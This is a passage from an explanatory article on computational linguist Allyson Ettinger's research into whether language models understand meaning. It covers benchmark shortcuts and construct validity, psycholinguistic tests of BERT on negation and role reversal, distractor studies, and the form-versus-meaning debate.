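# Allyson Ettinger on whether language models understand meaning

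## What Ettinger means by "understanding", and why benchmark scores do not show it

Allyson Ettinger is a computational linguist who tests whether language models work out the meaning of the text they process. A language model assigns probabilities to words in context, so it can predict a missing word or the next one. Between 2019 and 2023, Ettinger argued that such models could get high scores on tests of "language understanding" using shortcuts that have little to do with meaning, and that the models of those years did far worse once researchers removed the shortcuts. She trained in linguistics and the cognitive neuroscience of language, and was on the faculty of the University of Chicago when she formed this view. She has since moved to the Allen Institute for AI.

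### Training by prediction, scoring by benchmark

Ettinger (2022) illustrates training with the sentence "She peeled and sliced the ___ into a bowl" in *"Understanding" and prediction*, a set of slides for a November seminar. The developers hide a word, here "banana", and the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. They then adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to lower −log p(banana | rest of the sentence), which reaches zero only when the model gives the hidden word a probability of 1. Because the hidden words come from the text itself, nobody has to label anything, and the model can train on enormous amounts of text. BERT, the 2018 Google model that Ettinger studied most closely, fills gaps using the words on both sides, whereas most later models predict the next word from the words before it.

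After this stage, called pre-training, developers adapt the model to tasks such as answering questions or judging whether a review is favourable. They score the result on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with known answers. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report these scores as if they were abilities, crediting a model that scores well on mathematics problems with mathematical reasoning. By 2021 models had overtaken people on some language benchmarks. In the abstract of a talk at Ohio State University that year, Ettinger started from this fact and asked whether the models had achieved "understanding", a word she puts in quotation marks.

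### A definition that allows for tests

In *Shades of meaning composition*, slides for a workshop panel in June 2022, Ettinger defines the goal as a human-level ability to "extract, represent, and deploy information conveyed in input". One of her examples is "Three singing rabbits walked into the local bar last Wednesday afternoon". Someone who understands this sentence can work out who walked, where and when, keep that information in mind, and use it to answer questions. Readers understand it easily even though hardly any of them will have seen it before, so they cannot be relying on a memory of it. They build its meaning from the words and the way the words combine, which linguists call composition and Ettinger calls "the critical alternative to infinite memorization".

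The phrase "human-level" matters because, as Ettinger points out, almost anything satisfies the usual definition of composition, which is that the meaning of the whole is some function of the meanings of the parts. Models store words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Averaging the vectors of "waitress", "served" and "customer" meets this definition, but it gives the same result whether the waitress served the customer or the customer served the waitress. Ettinger wants a model to arrive at the meaning that people would derive.

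Ettinger's definition leaves out some things that other people include in "understanding", such as consciousness and contact with the rabbits, bars and other things that words refer to. Researchers can test for understanding in her sense by examining a model's answers and measuring the vectors inside it. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, separates accounts of understanding as reliable behaviour from accounts of it as internal representation, and argues that the first is necessary and the second sufficient. Ettinger's definition includes both without ranking them.

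In the Ohio State abstract, Ettinger's premise is the weaker one that understanding "will necessarily involve" the capacity to extract and deploy meaning. That is enough for a negative result, because a model that lacks this capacity does not understand, whatever else understanding requires. A philosopher who thinks understanding requires consciousness can accept that finding. But if a model passed every test of this capacity, it would understand by the definition in the slides, and the philosopher could reject that definition.

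### The argument about benchmarks

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A model matches or beats people on a benchmark meant to test understanding.
2. The items in the benchmark contain cues that correlate with the right answers, such as the number of words that two sentences share.
3. A model that used those cues, without working out what the sentences mean, would also score well.
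4. So the score alone does not show that the model understands.

A cue used in this way is a shallow heuristic. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) explain in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* why we should expect models to learn such heuristics. If a shortcut gives the right output on most training examples, training puts little pressure on the model to learn anything harder.

The conclusion in step 4 is about evidence. A high score should raise one's confidence that a model understands only to the extent that P(high score | understands) exceeds P(high score | does not understand). When a good cue is available, the two probabilities are close, so a high score should barely change one's confidence. It is no reason to think the model lacks understanding, since a model that did understand would do just as well on the same items. Finding a cue in a benchmark also doesn't prove that any given model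 used it. Ettinger writes in the slides that "performance is inflated by shallower factors", which allows that some of the performance is real.

Distinguishing a model that uses meaning from one that uses cues requires test items on which the two would give different answers. In the workshop slides, Ettinger describes how to make them. The researcher first specifies what a model should represent or do if it has captured the meaning, then identifies heuristics that could produce the same success and removes the cues they depend on. The average of word vectors can be used to check the second step. It holds no record of word order, so on questions about who did what to whom it should score no better than chance, or 50%. If it does better, the items still contain cues that give away the answer. In a 2018 study that Ettinger summarises in the slides, the average scored 51.3% on such questions,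 and four trained systems for turning sentences into vectors scored between 50.1% and 63.7%.

### "Arms control" and "control arms"

In *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (2020), Ettinger and her doctoral student Lang Yu applied the recipe to two-word phrases. They extracted phrase vectors from five models of the time, including BERT. Because these models produce a separate vector for every word at every layer, they tested all the layers and, at each one, five ways of getting a single vector for the phrase, such as averaging the word vectors or using only the last word's vector.

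Yu and Ettinger's similarity test used 3,345 pairs of phrases that people had rated from 0 to 1 for closeness of meaning. "Average person" and "ordinary citizen" got 0.724, while "average person" and "country" got 0.255. For each pair, they computed the cosine of the angle between the model's vectors for the two phrases, u·v / (|u||v|), which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. They correlated these cosines with the human ratings. For the paraphrase test, they trained a small classifier to decide from the two vectors whether the phrases mean the same thing, as "are crucial" and "is absolutely vital" do.

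A model could do well on both tests by registering which words are present and ignoring how they combine, because phrases with words in common tend to have similar meanings. Yu and Ettinger therefore reran the similarity test on only the 410 pairs in which the second phrase is the first one reversed. "Arms control" and "control arms" share all their words, and so do "adult female" and "female adult", yet people rated the similarity of the first pair 0.473 and the second 0.812, a difference that word overlap cannot explain. In the paraphrase test, they made every pair share exactly half its words, whether or not it was a paraphrase. For example, "communication infrastructure" is paired with "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase and with "data infrastructure" as a non-paraphrase.

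On the full sets, the models agreed well with people. A follow-up paper, *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (Yu and Ettinger, 2021), reports paraphrase accuracy of over 90% on these sets. With overlap controlled, accuracy fell to slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. It reached about 60% at best, when the models saw the phrases inside full sentences. Correlations on the reversed pairs were often close to zero, and the strongest was below 0.3 even when the phrases appeared in sentences.

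Scores were bound to drop somewhat, because the words in a phrase contribute to its meaning and the control removes that contribution. But they dropped so far that little was left, and that counts against the models. The controlled paraphrase test, with 11,770 pairs, came out the same way as the test with 410 reversed pairs, which might be too little evidence on their own, since many are odd as English. The models did pass a third test, which required the vector for "horse ran" to be closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and the vector for "color ran" to be closer to "dissolve". Yu and Ettinger suspected word association here too, since the pattern across models resembled the uncontrolled results, but they left the question open because they had only four sets of items, too few to control.

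In the follow-up, Yu and Ettinger tried to fix the weakness with further training. One of their datasets consists of sentence pairs made by scrambling words, so that nearly all pairs overlap heavily whether or not they are paraphrases. Training on it therefore seemed likely to make a model use more than word content. The models learned the task, with accuracies between 80% and 91%, but mostly did no better on the controlled phrase tests. Yu and Ettinger then found that this dataset also contained a cue that models could exploit. A classifier given only the distance between the swapped words, relative to the sentence's length, got 71% of the pairs right. Training on the sentiment of phrases helped a little more. It raised BERT's best correlation on the reversed pairs from about 0.2 to about 0.39, though most of the other results hardly changed.

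Tests on whole sentences support the same conclusion. McCoy and colleagues tested whether four models, again including BERT, could tell if one sentence implies another. On some pairs, a model that relied on shared words would answer wrongly. For example, it would infer "The actor paid the judge" from "The actor was paid by the judge". All four models had scored well on the standard benchmark for this task, but on these pairs their accuracy was mostly below 10%, when guessing would have given 50%.

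Ettinger herself raises an objection to the phrase results, on a slide headed "Fair test?". The models may encode composed meaning that the researchers missed because they looked at the wrong vectors or used the wrong method to read them. The 2020 paper partly addressed this by testing every layer, several kinds of vector, and a trained classifier as well as cosine similarity, but no such search can be complete. Ettinger therefore turns to word prediction, which she calls the "maximally fair test for meaning". She reasons that whatever these models learn, they learn because it helps them predict words, so if they encode meaning, it should show up in their predictions. Her study of BERT takes this approach, using materials from experiments on human readers.

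### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

Researchers now discuss this problem as one of construct validity, a term from psychology for how well a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmark articles define what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concern concepts with no agreed meaning. Only 53.4% of the articles offer evidence that the benchmark measures its target, and 16% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

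*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an exam written for people is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand things in the ways that people do. A teacher can use a few well-chosen questions to infer how well a student grasps a concept because students go wrong in familiar ways. If a model's errors follow some other pattern, the same few answers don't support that inference, even when the questions contain no cue that gives away the answer. This goes beyond Ettinger's argument, which depends on such a cue.

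Some benchmarks still contain cues of the kind she had in mind. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, in the version that pairs each question with one true and one false answer. They built a simple classifier that uses six surface features of an answer, including its length and the number of negations. Without access to the question, it separates true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. In another benchmark, HaluEval QA, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3, so length alone is nearly enough to tell them apart. Some of the 14 benchmarks in the audit had almost no such cues. Namjoo and colleagues also concede that negation is a partly legitimate signal in TruthfulQA, because the test is about popular misconceptions and "no" is often the correct reply.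 Their audit supports steps 2 and 3 of the argument for a benchmark in current use, but it does not establish that leading models get their scores by using these cues.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks. If benchmark labels were informative, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. This was often not true of capability benchmarks. They may all measure the same general ability, and Kearns finds that estimates of ability drawn from many benchmarks tend to collapse into a measure of model size. General ability would not be a shallow heuristic in Ettinger's sense, but if that is what the benchmarks measure, a high score under the label "comprehension" would reveal little about comprehension in particular. The mismatch has practical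 consequences for BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do, and that this score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

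## Tests borrowed from experiments on human readers

Ettinger needed controlled items, and psychologists had already written them for experiments on what information people use, and how soon, as they read a sentence word by word. In *What BERT Is Not*, posted in 2019 and published in 2020, she took sentences from four such experiments, cut each one off before a critical word, and recorded which words BERT predicted there. She tested two sizes of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million parameters.

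In these items, everything informative comes before the gap. Ettinger put only a full stop and an end marker after it, so that BERT would predict one final word and not the start of a longer phrase. The same tests also work on models that process text only from left to right, and *Life after BERT* (2022) later used them on such models.

### Cloze probability and the N400

The cloze probability of a word is the share of people who choose it to fill a blank in a sentence. If 74 out of 100 people write "lipstick", its cloze probability is .74. People have time to think during this task, so their answers reflect everything they have understood.

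The N400 is a dip in the voltage at the scalp about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and it is larger when the word fits the context poorly. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered it in 1980 with sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* (Haase, Spychalska and Werning, 2019) summarises later findings that the N400 shrinks as cloze probability rises and grows with −log p(word | context). Developers also train language models to reduce −log p(word | context).

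Ettinger chose experiments in which people's considered answers depend on some piece of information, but the N400 does not appear to reflect it. She reasoned that such information must be hard to use quickly, so a model that relies on partial cues should make mistakes on the same items. The N400 results also suggest what answers such a model would give.

Ettinger used the human data to choose test items and set the standard for a good answer, not to test whether BERT resembles a human mind. In her later slides, she advises against treating models like BERT as accounts of how people compose meaning, though she thinks they may resemble people's quick, heuristic predictions.

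Scoring word predictions also avoids the doubt about the method used in the phrase tests, because BERT does its usual task without an added classifier or further training.

### Three measures

Ettinger explains her measures with a story about a mother who isn't eating her soup because she doesn't have a ___.

- **Accuracy:** is "spoon" among the model's k most probable words, where k is 1 or 5?
- **Sensitivity:** does "spoon" get more probability than a bad completion such as "knife"?
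- **Qualitative analysis:** what are the model's top words, and what information could have led to them?

Measuring accuracy can be too harsh, because a sensible word counts as an error if few people chose it. A model can pass the sensitivity test even when it gives both of the words being compared a very low probability, so that test can be too lenient.

### Inferring the situation

The commonsense set has 34 contexts from a 1999 experiment by Kara Federmeier and Marta Kutas. Each has two sentences, and the second makes full sense only in light of the first. In one, a man can't get the red colour off his face after a kiss, and he asks the woman to stop wearing that ___. People answer "lipstick". "Mascara" and "bracelet" are both wrong, but "mascara" produces a smaller N400 than "bracelet", perhaps because mascara, like lipstick, is make-up.

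The larger BERT had the expected word in its top five predictions for 52.9% of the contexts, or 18 of the 34. Ettinger then altered the contexts to find out which information it was using. When she shuffled the words of the first sentence, accuracy fell to 39.2% on average. When she instead cut the second sentence down to the two words before the gap, it fell to 32.4%. BERT was therefore using word order and more distant words to some extent. But with both changes, when the context hardly made sense, accuracy was still 21.3%. Many of the items BERT still got right after a change contained a giveaway word, such as "checkmate" for chess or "touchdown" for football.

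Its mistakes tend to fit the sentence with the blank but not the situation described in the sentence before it. In one item, snow has piled up on the drive and the family can't get the car out. The next sentence is "When Albert woke up, his father handed him a ___". The larger BERT's top five words were "note", "letter", "gun", "blanket" and "newspaper". A father might hand his son any of these, but none would help clear the snow. In another item, Pablo wants to cut lumber and asks to borrow his neighbour's ___, and BERT's top words were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment".

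In the sensitivity test, the larger BERT gave the good completion a higher probability than either bad one in 79.4% of items, compared with about a third expected from guessing. Many of the differences were tiny, and the figure fell to 58.8% when Ettinger required a difference above .01. She considers this threshold very generous because the average difference in people's cloze probabilities is about .74.

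The .01 threshold is stricter than it looks because BERT spreads its probability over a vocabulary of about 30,000 words. If BERT gave "lipstick" .009 and "mascara" .00001, it would fail despite rating "lipstick" 900 times as probable. Ettinger warns that cloze values and model probabilities are not directly comparable. The drop to 58.8% is good evidence that BERT was less certain than people are, but weaker evidence that it couldn't distinguish the words.

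### Who served whom

The role-reversal set has 88 sentences in pairs. One sentence begins "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ___", and its partner swaps "customer" and "waitress". "Served" is a natural ending only in the first, where the waitress serves the customer. People's cloze answers reflect this, but the N400 to "served" is about the same in both versions.

The larger BERT ranked the expected verb among its top five predictions for 37.5% of the sentences. In 86.4% of cases, it gave a verb a higher probability in the right version than in the reversed one. This fell to 43.2% when the difference had to exceed .01.

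People don't agree much on how to complete these sentences either, which matters when interpreting the accuracy figure. On the sentences where people agreed most, the larger BERT reached 52.9%. In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) used GPT-3 to help write roughly 1,500 sentences of the same kind, then asked two people to complete a sample. The two people's answers matched the target verb only 10% of the time.

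The waitress pair shows why Ettinger needed more than one measure. The larger BERT ranked "served" first in both versions, so in one it predicted that the customer had served the waitress, rather than tipped or thanked her. Yet it gave "served" a probability .6 lower in that version, so it easily passed the sensitivity test. Ettinger concludes that BERT could distinguish the word orders, and that its weakness was in knowing what tends to happen between waitresses and customers, or what the roles imply.

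Ettinger also replaced one noun at a time with a generic word. The larger BERT's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 18.2% when she replaced the object and to 21.6% when she replaced the subject. The smaller BERT's accuracy started at 27.3%, barely changed when she replaced the object, and fell to 22.7% when she replaced the subject. The larger model made more use of the combination of nouns.

### "A robin is not a ___"

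The best-known result comes from a test built on 18 simple nouns. Given "A robin is a ___", BERT passes if it assigns "bird" a higher probability than "tree", because "bird" makes the sentence true. Ettinger then changes the prompt to "A robin is not a ___", which "tree" makes true, so BERT passes only if it assigns "tree" the higher probability. If "not" had no effect on a model's predictions, the model would pass every affirmative item and fail every negative one.

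Both sizes of BERT scored 100% on the affirmative sentences and 0% on the negative ones. The larger BERT's top words for "A robin is a ___" were "bird", "robin", "person", "hunter" and "pigeon". For "A robin is not a ___", they were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

The N400 shows a similar pattern. These sentences come from *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification* (Fischler, Bloom and colleagues, 1983), in which people judged whether statements such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle" were true. In negative sentences, true endings produced a larger N400 than false ones. Fischler and colleagues concluded that the N400 reflected a mismatch between the two nouns at an early stage of comprehension, not the falseness of the sentence.

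BERT could score 0% even if "not" had a large effect on its predictions. For example, "bird" could be 1,000 times more probable than "tree" in the affirmative sentence and only 10 times more probable in the negative one. The evidence that "not" had little effect is that BERT's top predictions stayed largely the same when it was added.

### Natural and unnatural negatives

Ettinger then added 16 contexts from *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle* (Nieuwland and Kuperberg, 2008), which had separated whether a negative statement is true from whether anyone would say it. "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" and "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" are both true, but the second is an odd thing to say. False words produced a larger N400 than true ones in natural negatives, as in affirmative sentences, but there was no reliable difference in odd negatives.

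BERT's results split even more sharply, with the larger BERT giving the true word more probability in 100% of the natural negative sentences and 0% of the less natural ones. Ettinger doubts that naturalness itself made the difference. She thinks the likely cause is that statements like the natural ones appear more often in the training text.

Chance is unlikely to explain this result, even with only eight negative sentences of each kind. If eight passes were distributed at random among 16 sentences, all eight would be of the same kind about once in 6,400 tries. BERT also can't have relied only on which word suits the topic, because it would then have chosen the same word with and without "not", passing one version of each context and failing the other. The larger BERT passed 75% of the natural affirmative sentences and all of the natural negative ones, so the negation reversed its choice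 in at least six of the eight contexts.

Frequency could explain this reversal, since a model can learn that "isn't very" often comes before certain adjectives without learning what "not" does to a sentence. Some of BERT's predictions fit this explanation. Its top five for "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___" included both "easy" and "difficult". But Ettinger reports no counts of such phrases, so her explanation remains a conjecture that researchers could check against the training text.

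It is not clear that a model that understood "not" should predict the true word in the unnatural sentences, so those sentences don't settle the matter. A word's probability depends on what people write, and people rarely write "A robin is not a tree". Nieuwland and Kuperberg point out that people normally use negation to reject something that might have been true, as in "A whale is not a fish". Their raters gave sentences like the one about bulletproof vests 4.77 out of 5 for truth but 1.93 for naturalness. After "Bulletproof vests aren't very", a reader would more likely expect "comfortable" or "cheap".

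People are also unlikely to write "A robin is not a bird." So the test compares two improbable endings, and knowing which is true isn't enough to tell which is more probable. Haase and colleagues add that a negative sentence on its own does little to help a reader predict its ending, because so many endings would make it true.

Ettinger accepts much of this. In her slides, she calls the result unsurprising, since "A robin is not" does not point to any particular word and it makes sense to fall back on "robin". She still counts the behaviour as a predictive heuristic, not a use of meaning. That describes BERT's predictions fairly, but it leaves open whether BERT had information about negation that these sentences gave it no reason to use. Her argument that word prediction is the fairest test is strongest for items like the snowy drive, where understanding the situation leads to the word people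 would write, and weakest for the robin sentence. This is partly why her later tests with distracting words use facts that do help prediction.

### Larger sets and fuller contexts

Ettinger cautions that her sets are small and that other wordings might give other results. Shivagunde and colleagues expanded the simple negation and role-reversal sets to about 1,500 sentences each. They estimated that the original negation set had a power of 0.01, meaning a 1% chance of detecting a real difference between the two best models, and that the original role-reversal set had a power of 0.26. The original sets are therefore of little use for ranking models, but their low power does not affect whether BERT failed all 18 negative items.

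Expanding the test weakened the evidence for BERT's success more than the evidence for its failure. On the original affirmative sentences, the larger BERT always had the right category in its top five guesses, but its accuracy fell to 65.1% on one new set and 53.8% on another. Some of the new items were harder to guess, since people giving a single answer matched the target only 58.5% and 45.5% of the time.

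Shivagunde and colleagues also found BERT more sensitive to negation on their larger set than on the original, and suggested that the original's small size had skewed earlier findings. But they counted a model as sensitive whenever "not" changed its top word. By that measure, the larger BERT passes on the robin sentence because its top word changed from "bird" to "robin", even though "A robin is not a robin" is false.

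A more serious challenge is that the test sentences lack context. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, had found independently of Ettinger that negating a factual statement barely changed what models predicted. Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, objected to both studies. They argued that someone might well say "Birds cannot fly", for instance while looking at an ostrich, and that the models' problem might be working out which situation an isolated sentence belongs to.

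They therefore supplied one. For example, the first sentence introduces Jessica, a printer who doesn't like to draw, and the model must then predict what she does like to do. The text itself now rules out "draw". They picked verbs that each model was already inclined to predict, and counted how often it repeated them. Nearly all the models, including both sizes of BERT, repeated the verb less often after a negative sentence than after an affirmative one. The best result came from RoBERTa, a 2019 model with BERT's design and more training, after they had trained it further on negative sentences. It repeated the verb about 8% of the time after a negative sentence and 52% after an affirmative one.

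Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, found that this comparison was not well controlled, because the affirmative sentences described a person who "tries to" do something "as often as possible" and so differed from the negative ones in more than negation. They began with pairs like "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___" and kept only those in which the model repeated the verb. Then they made one change at a time and measured how far the repetition rate fell from 100%. A model that understands negation should show large drops in the first two rows below and small ones in the last two.

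| Change | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger | RoBERTa, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doesn't like" in the first sentence | 1.2 | 16.5 | 82.8 |
| "Isn't happy" in the second sentence | 3.6 | 44.7 | 64.7 |
| Both negations, so the verb fits again | 1.5 | 9.7 | 43.5 |
| "Very happy", with no negation | 25.5 | 42.9 | 26.0 |

The smaller BERT hardly responded to negation. The larger one responded about as much to "isn't" as to "very", so its drop with "isn't" can't be attributed to negation. Giving BERT a context therefore did not help it handle negation, and Ettinger's finding holds for BERT beyond the robin sentences.

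RoBERTa did much better. Kletz and colleagues describe its drops on the control sentences as small, and although 43.5 points seems large, another check supports their interpretation. When they replaced the pronoun with a name, the negation in the first sentence cut repetition by 64.1 points if both sentences used the same name, but by only 1.9 points if the second was about someone else of the same gender. The model was linking the negation to the right person, though it still often predicted verbs that the text had ruled out.

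In *What BERT Is Not*, Ettinger suggested that models trained to predict words "may not be equipped" to learn what "not" implies. RoBERTa, which also learned by filling in hidden words, acquired at least part of what BERT lacked.

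## Whether predicting words can lead to understanding

BERT's failure to account for "not" in "A robin is not a ___" is understandable, because the word hardly helps predict what comes next. Ettinger suspects a more basic problem with what training on word prediction rewards. In Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don’t Know What Stuff Isn’t* (2023), she says that "the task of prediction is not equivalent to the task of understanding".

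### The argument in three steps

Put together from her slides, papers and interview, the argument is:

1. Training rewards a model for using whatever helps it predict words.
2. In much ordinary text, a model can predict well from which words tend to occur together and which came up recently, without working out what the sentences mean.
3. So training need not produce a robust grasp of meaning, and when a test sets meaning against these cues, we should expect models to fall back on the cues.

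Step 1 follows from how developers train the models. For step 2, Ettinger told Quanta Magazine that "robin" and "bird" probably occur together very often, which makes each a good clue to the other.

The words "need not" in step 3 are important, because practising one task can teach another. Suppose a shortcut finds the right word in 98 contexts out of 100, and finding it in the other two requires the meaning of the sentence. A model that used the meaning would predict slightly better, so training would still push the model, though weakly, towards using it. Whether the model learned to do so would depend on its size, the amount of text and how hard the skill is to learn. Someone could therefore accept steps 1 and 2 and still expect a large enough model to understand. Ettinger does not rule this out in her slides, where she writes that the training objective "may come with fundamental limitations".

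Ettinger contrasts models with children, who in her view learn language by mapping words to concepts and judging whether what they hear is true. That would explain why "not" is easier for a child than for a model, since it reverses whether a sentence is true. People predict words too, as Ettinger assumes in her research on reading, so the contrast depends on what else children do with a sentence. She told Quanta she suspected that mastering negation would require a training goal other than predicting words.

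### A country that doesn't matter

A fair test of step 3 needs text whose meaning helps with the prediction. *Sorting through the noise* (Pandia and Ettinger, 2021) started from short passages such as "Sebastian lives in France. The capital of Sebastian's country is ___". A model might answer "Paris" because it has registered where Sebastian lives, or because the word "France" is followed by a sentence about a capital.

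They distinguished between these explanations by adding attractors, words that are irrelevant to the answer but might lead a model to a wrong one. The attractors could describe other people or Sebastian himself.

| Kind of attractor | About someone else | About Sebastian |
|---|---|---|
| Another country | Rowan lives in Indonesia | has visited Indonesia |
| Another capital | Rowan lives in Jakarta | has visited Jakarta |
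| Unrelated | Rowan drives a car | drives a car |

In other passages, the models had to fill in what a florist sells, which country a monument is in, or what a player scores in a given sport. The set had 40,928 items, with up to three attractors in each. Pandia and Ettinger tested eight models: two sizes of BERT, two of RoBERTa and four of GPT-2, a left-to-right model whose largest version has about 1.6 billion parameters. They kept only passages that every model completed correctly without attractors. In the Paris example, each model had to give "Paris" a higher probability than any other capital in the set, so later mistakes could not come from ignorance of French geography.

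A single related attractor made the models choose the right word substantially less often and sharply lowered the probability they gave it (for example, "Paris"). Adding more attractors made little further difference, and a couple of models recovered somewhat, perhaps because models learn to give less weight to lists. Unrelated additions lowered the probability of the right word only gradually, and accuracy stayed very high, so the extra length was not the main problem. The models were also not simply copying a capital from the passage, since countries had much the same effect as capitals, and a passage that mentions only Indonesia does not contain the word "Jakarta".

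Word order also mattered. When the question was about Rowan, so that the distracting country, Sebastian's, came first, the steep drop disappeared for every model except the smallest GPT-2. The models seem to prefer recent words, but that can't fully explain the results, because a single distraction still clearly hurt performance in sentences like "Daniel knows that Jack lives in Beijing and he himself lives in Chile", where the relevant country comes last. Pandia and Ettinger suggest that models link a name to whatever follows it, which usually works because descriptions tend to come after names.

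These results support step 3. But all eight models learned by predicting words, and the larger RoBERTa resisted the attractors best. Larger models also mostly did better than smaller ones of the same type. Training by prediction had left these models with a weakness, but the pattern gives no reason to think more of the same training could not reduce it. Pandia and Ettinger leave open whether RoBERTa had better representations or was using cues they had not thought to remove.

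### What a wug inherits

Someone who learns that a wug is a robin can infer that a wug can fly. In *COMPS*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) tested whether 22 models, the largest with 6 billion parameters, make this kind of inference. They compared log p(can fly | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug) with the same log probability when "robin" is replaced by "penguin". A model passes if the robin version scores higher. Because both versions score the same phrase, "can fly", the phrase's frequency favors neither.

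"Wug" is a nonsense word, so a model can't pass the test by remembering a sentence about wugs. It could still pass because "robin" is more closely associated with "fly" than "penguin" is. Misra and colleagues therefore put both birds in the same passage, which says that a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin. To pass, the model has to give "can fly" a higher probability after "wug" than after "dax".

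| Test, using animals only | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| A robin or a penguin can fly | 67.1% |
| A wug is a robin, or a wug is a penguin | 68.9% |
| Both, with the penguin mentioned first | 59.2% |
| Both, with the penguin mentioned last | 47.2% |

The starting accuracy is modest partly because most of the wrong animals closely resemble the right ones, as when the choice is whether a zebra or a horse "has striped patterns". Adding the wug did not lower accuracy, but adding the dax did. Even the success with the wug is doubtful, because when a model had wrongly favoured the penguin in the plain sentences, it still chose correctly between the two wugs 41.3% of the time. A model that was reasoning from what it took to be true of penguins would have repeated its mistake.

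GPT-J, the largest of the 22 models, shows the effect of the distractor clearly. On one item, it scored "has hooves" at −2.15 for a fep that is a horse and −3.39 for a fep that is a dog (scores closer to zero mean more probable). When the passage added that a wug is a dog, the horse scored −3.62 and the dog −3.09. On the items GPT-J had answered correctly without a distractor, its accuracy was as low as 23.8% when the distractor came last. Guessing at random would give about 50%, so GPT-J was systematically assigning the property to whichever creature came last.

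Greater size had helped with Sebastian, but it did not help here. Among the left-to-right models in the main test, a late distractor hurt the larger ones more. Misra and colleagues also tested GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters, and versions trained further on code and human demonstrations, using 1,200 items per condition. The largest GPT-3 and its descendants scored about 91% without a distractor, but below chance with a late one.

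The wording may account for some of this. "Therefore" normally introduces a conclusion from the sentence just before it, so "Therefore, a wug" reads oddly after a sentence about a dax, and a reader might expect "is not a dax" to follow. This explanation doesn't apply when the penguin comes first, yet accuracy fell by almost ten points there too. Misra and colleagues also tested other changes to the wording. The models made the same choice 80% of the time with new nonsense words, and 90% of the time with "is a type of" in place of "is a".

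They also concede that they gave the models no instructions or examples, whereas psychologists explain the task to human participants. Examples might have helped, but they might also have introduced new shortcuts that would have needed their own controls.

### People guess too

One objection is that people use heuristics too. Pandia and Ettinger cite studies in which irrelevant words interfere with human reading, and the summary of Ettinger's 2021 TWIML AI interview, *What the Human Brain Can Tell Us About NLP Models*, includes the idea that pattern matching may not be exclusive to machines. Much of her research is about how people use such heuristics when they read.

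With Jiaxuan Li, she built a model of how people arrive at a quick interpretation of a sentence. It treats the sentence as a possibly garbled message and looks for a likely meaning:

p(m | s) ∝ p(s | m) × p(m)

Here s is the written sentence and m is a candidate interpretation. The probability p(m) is higher when m is more plausible, and p(s | m) is higher when few edits separate m from s. If a sentence describes a customer serving a waitress, swapping the two nouns is a small edit that makes the event far more plausible, so the quick interpretation is that the waitress served the customer.

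The N400 then reflects how well a word fits the quick interpretation, which is why "served" produces such a small N400. A later brain response, the P600, reflects how far the quick interpretation differs from the literal one. Li and Ettinger used language models to estimate plausibility from sentence probability, the N400 from word probability, and the P600 from the similarity of sentence vectors.

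The simulations closely matched the pattern of significant effects in a range of human experiments, including some that earlier theories of this kind could not explain. For example, people do show an N400 effect when they read a sentence in which a bull rides a cowboy. In the simulation, the quick interpretation of that sentence stays literal, so "ridden" fits badly. One simulation failed because the model changed "The dusty tabletop was devouring" to "The dusty tabletop was devoured", since lifeless subjects usually go with passive verbs. Readers do not appear to make that correction.

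Ettinger agrees that people take shortcuts, and she thinks language models approximate those shortcuts rather well. But she says that people, unlike the models, then reconcile the quick guess with what the sentence literally says. Someone who reads "Each morning to wake up I pour myself a steaming cup of salsa" expects coffee but ends up knowing that the cup contains salsa.

This answers the objection well for human reading, since people's considered answers do reflect who served whom. But it doesn't show that language models lack a comparable second step. The evidence for that comes from the tests with distractors, and Misra and colleagues say it is an open question whether people would resist the same distractors. People with time to think would presumably know where Sebastian lives, but they might do worse under time pressure.

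### Form, meaning and stochastic parrots

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, go further than Ettinger and conclude that a system trained on form alone cannot in principle learn meaning. By "form" they mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers can use them to communicate, and understanding as recovering what is communicated from the expression. They argue that form is not enough because speakers communicate about things outside language, and text contains only the expressions.

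They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers on separate islands. It learns to predict their replies so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them in small talk. Then the other speaker, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never connected the words "stick" or "bear" with the things they refer to, so it can't help.

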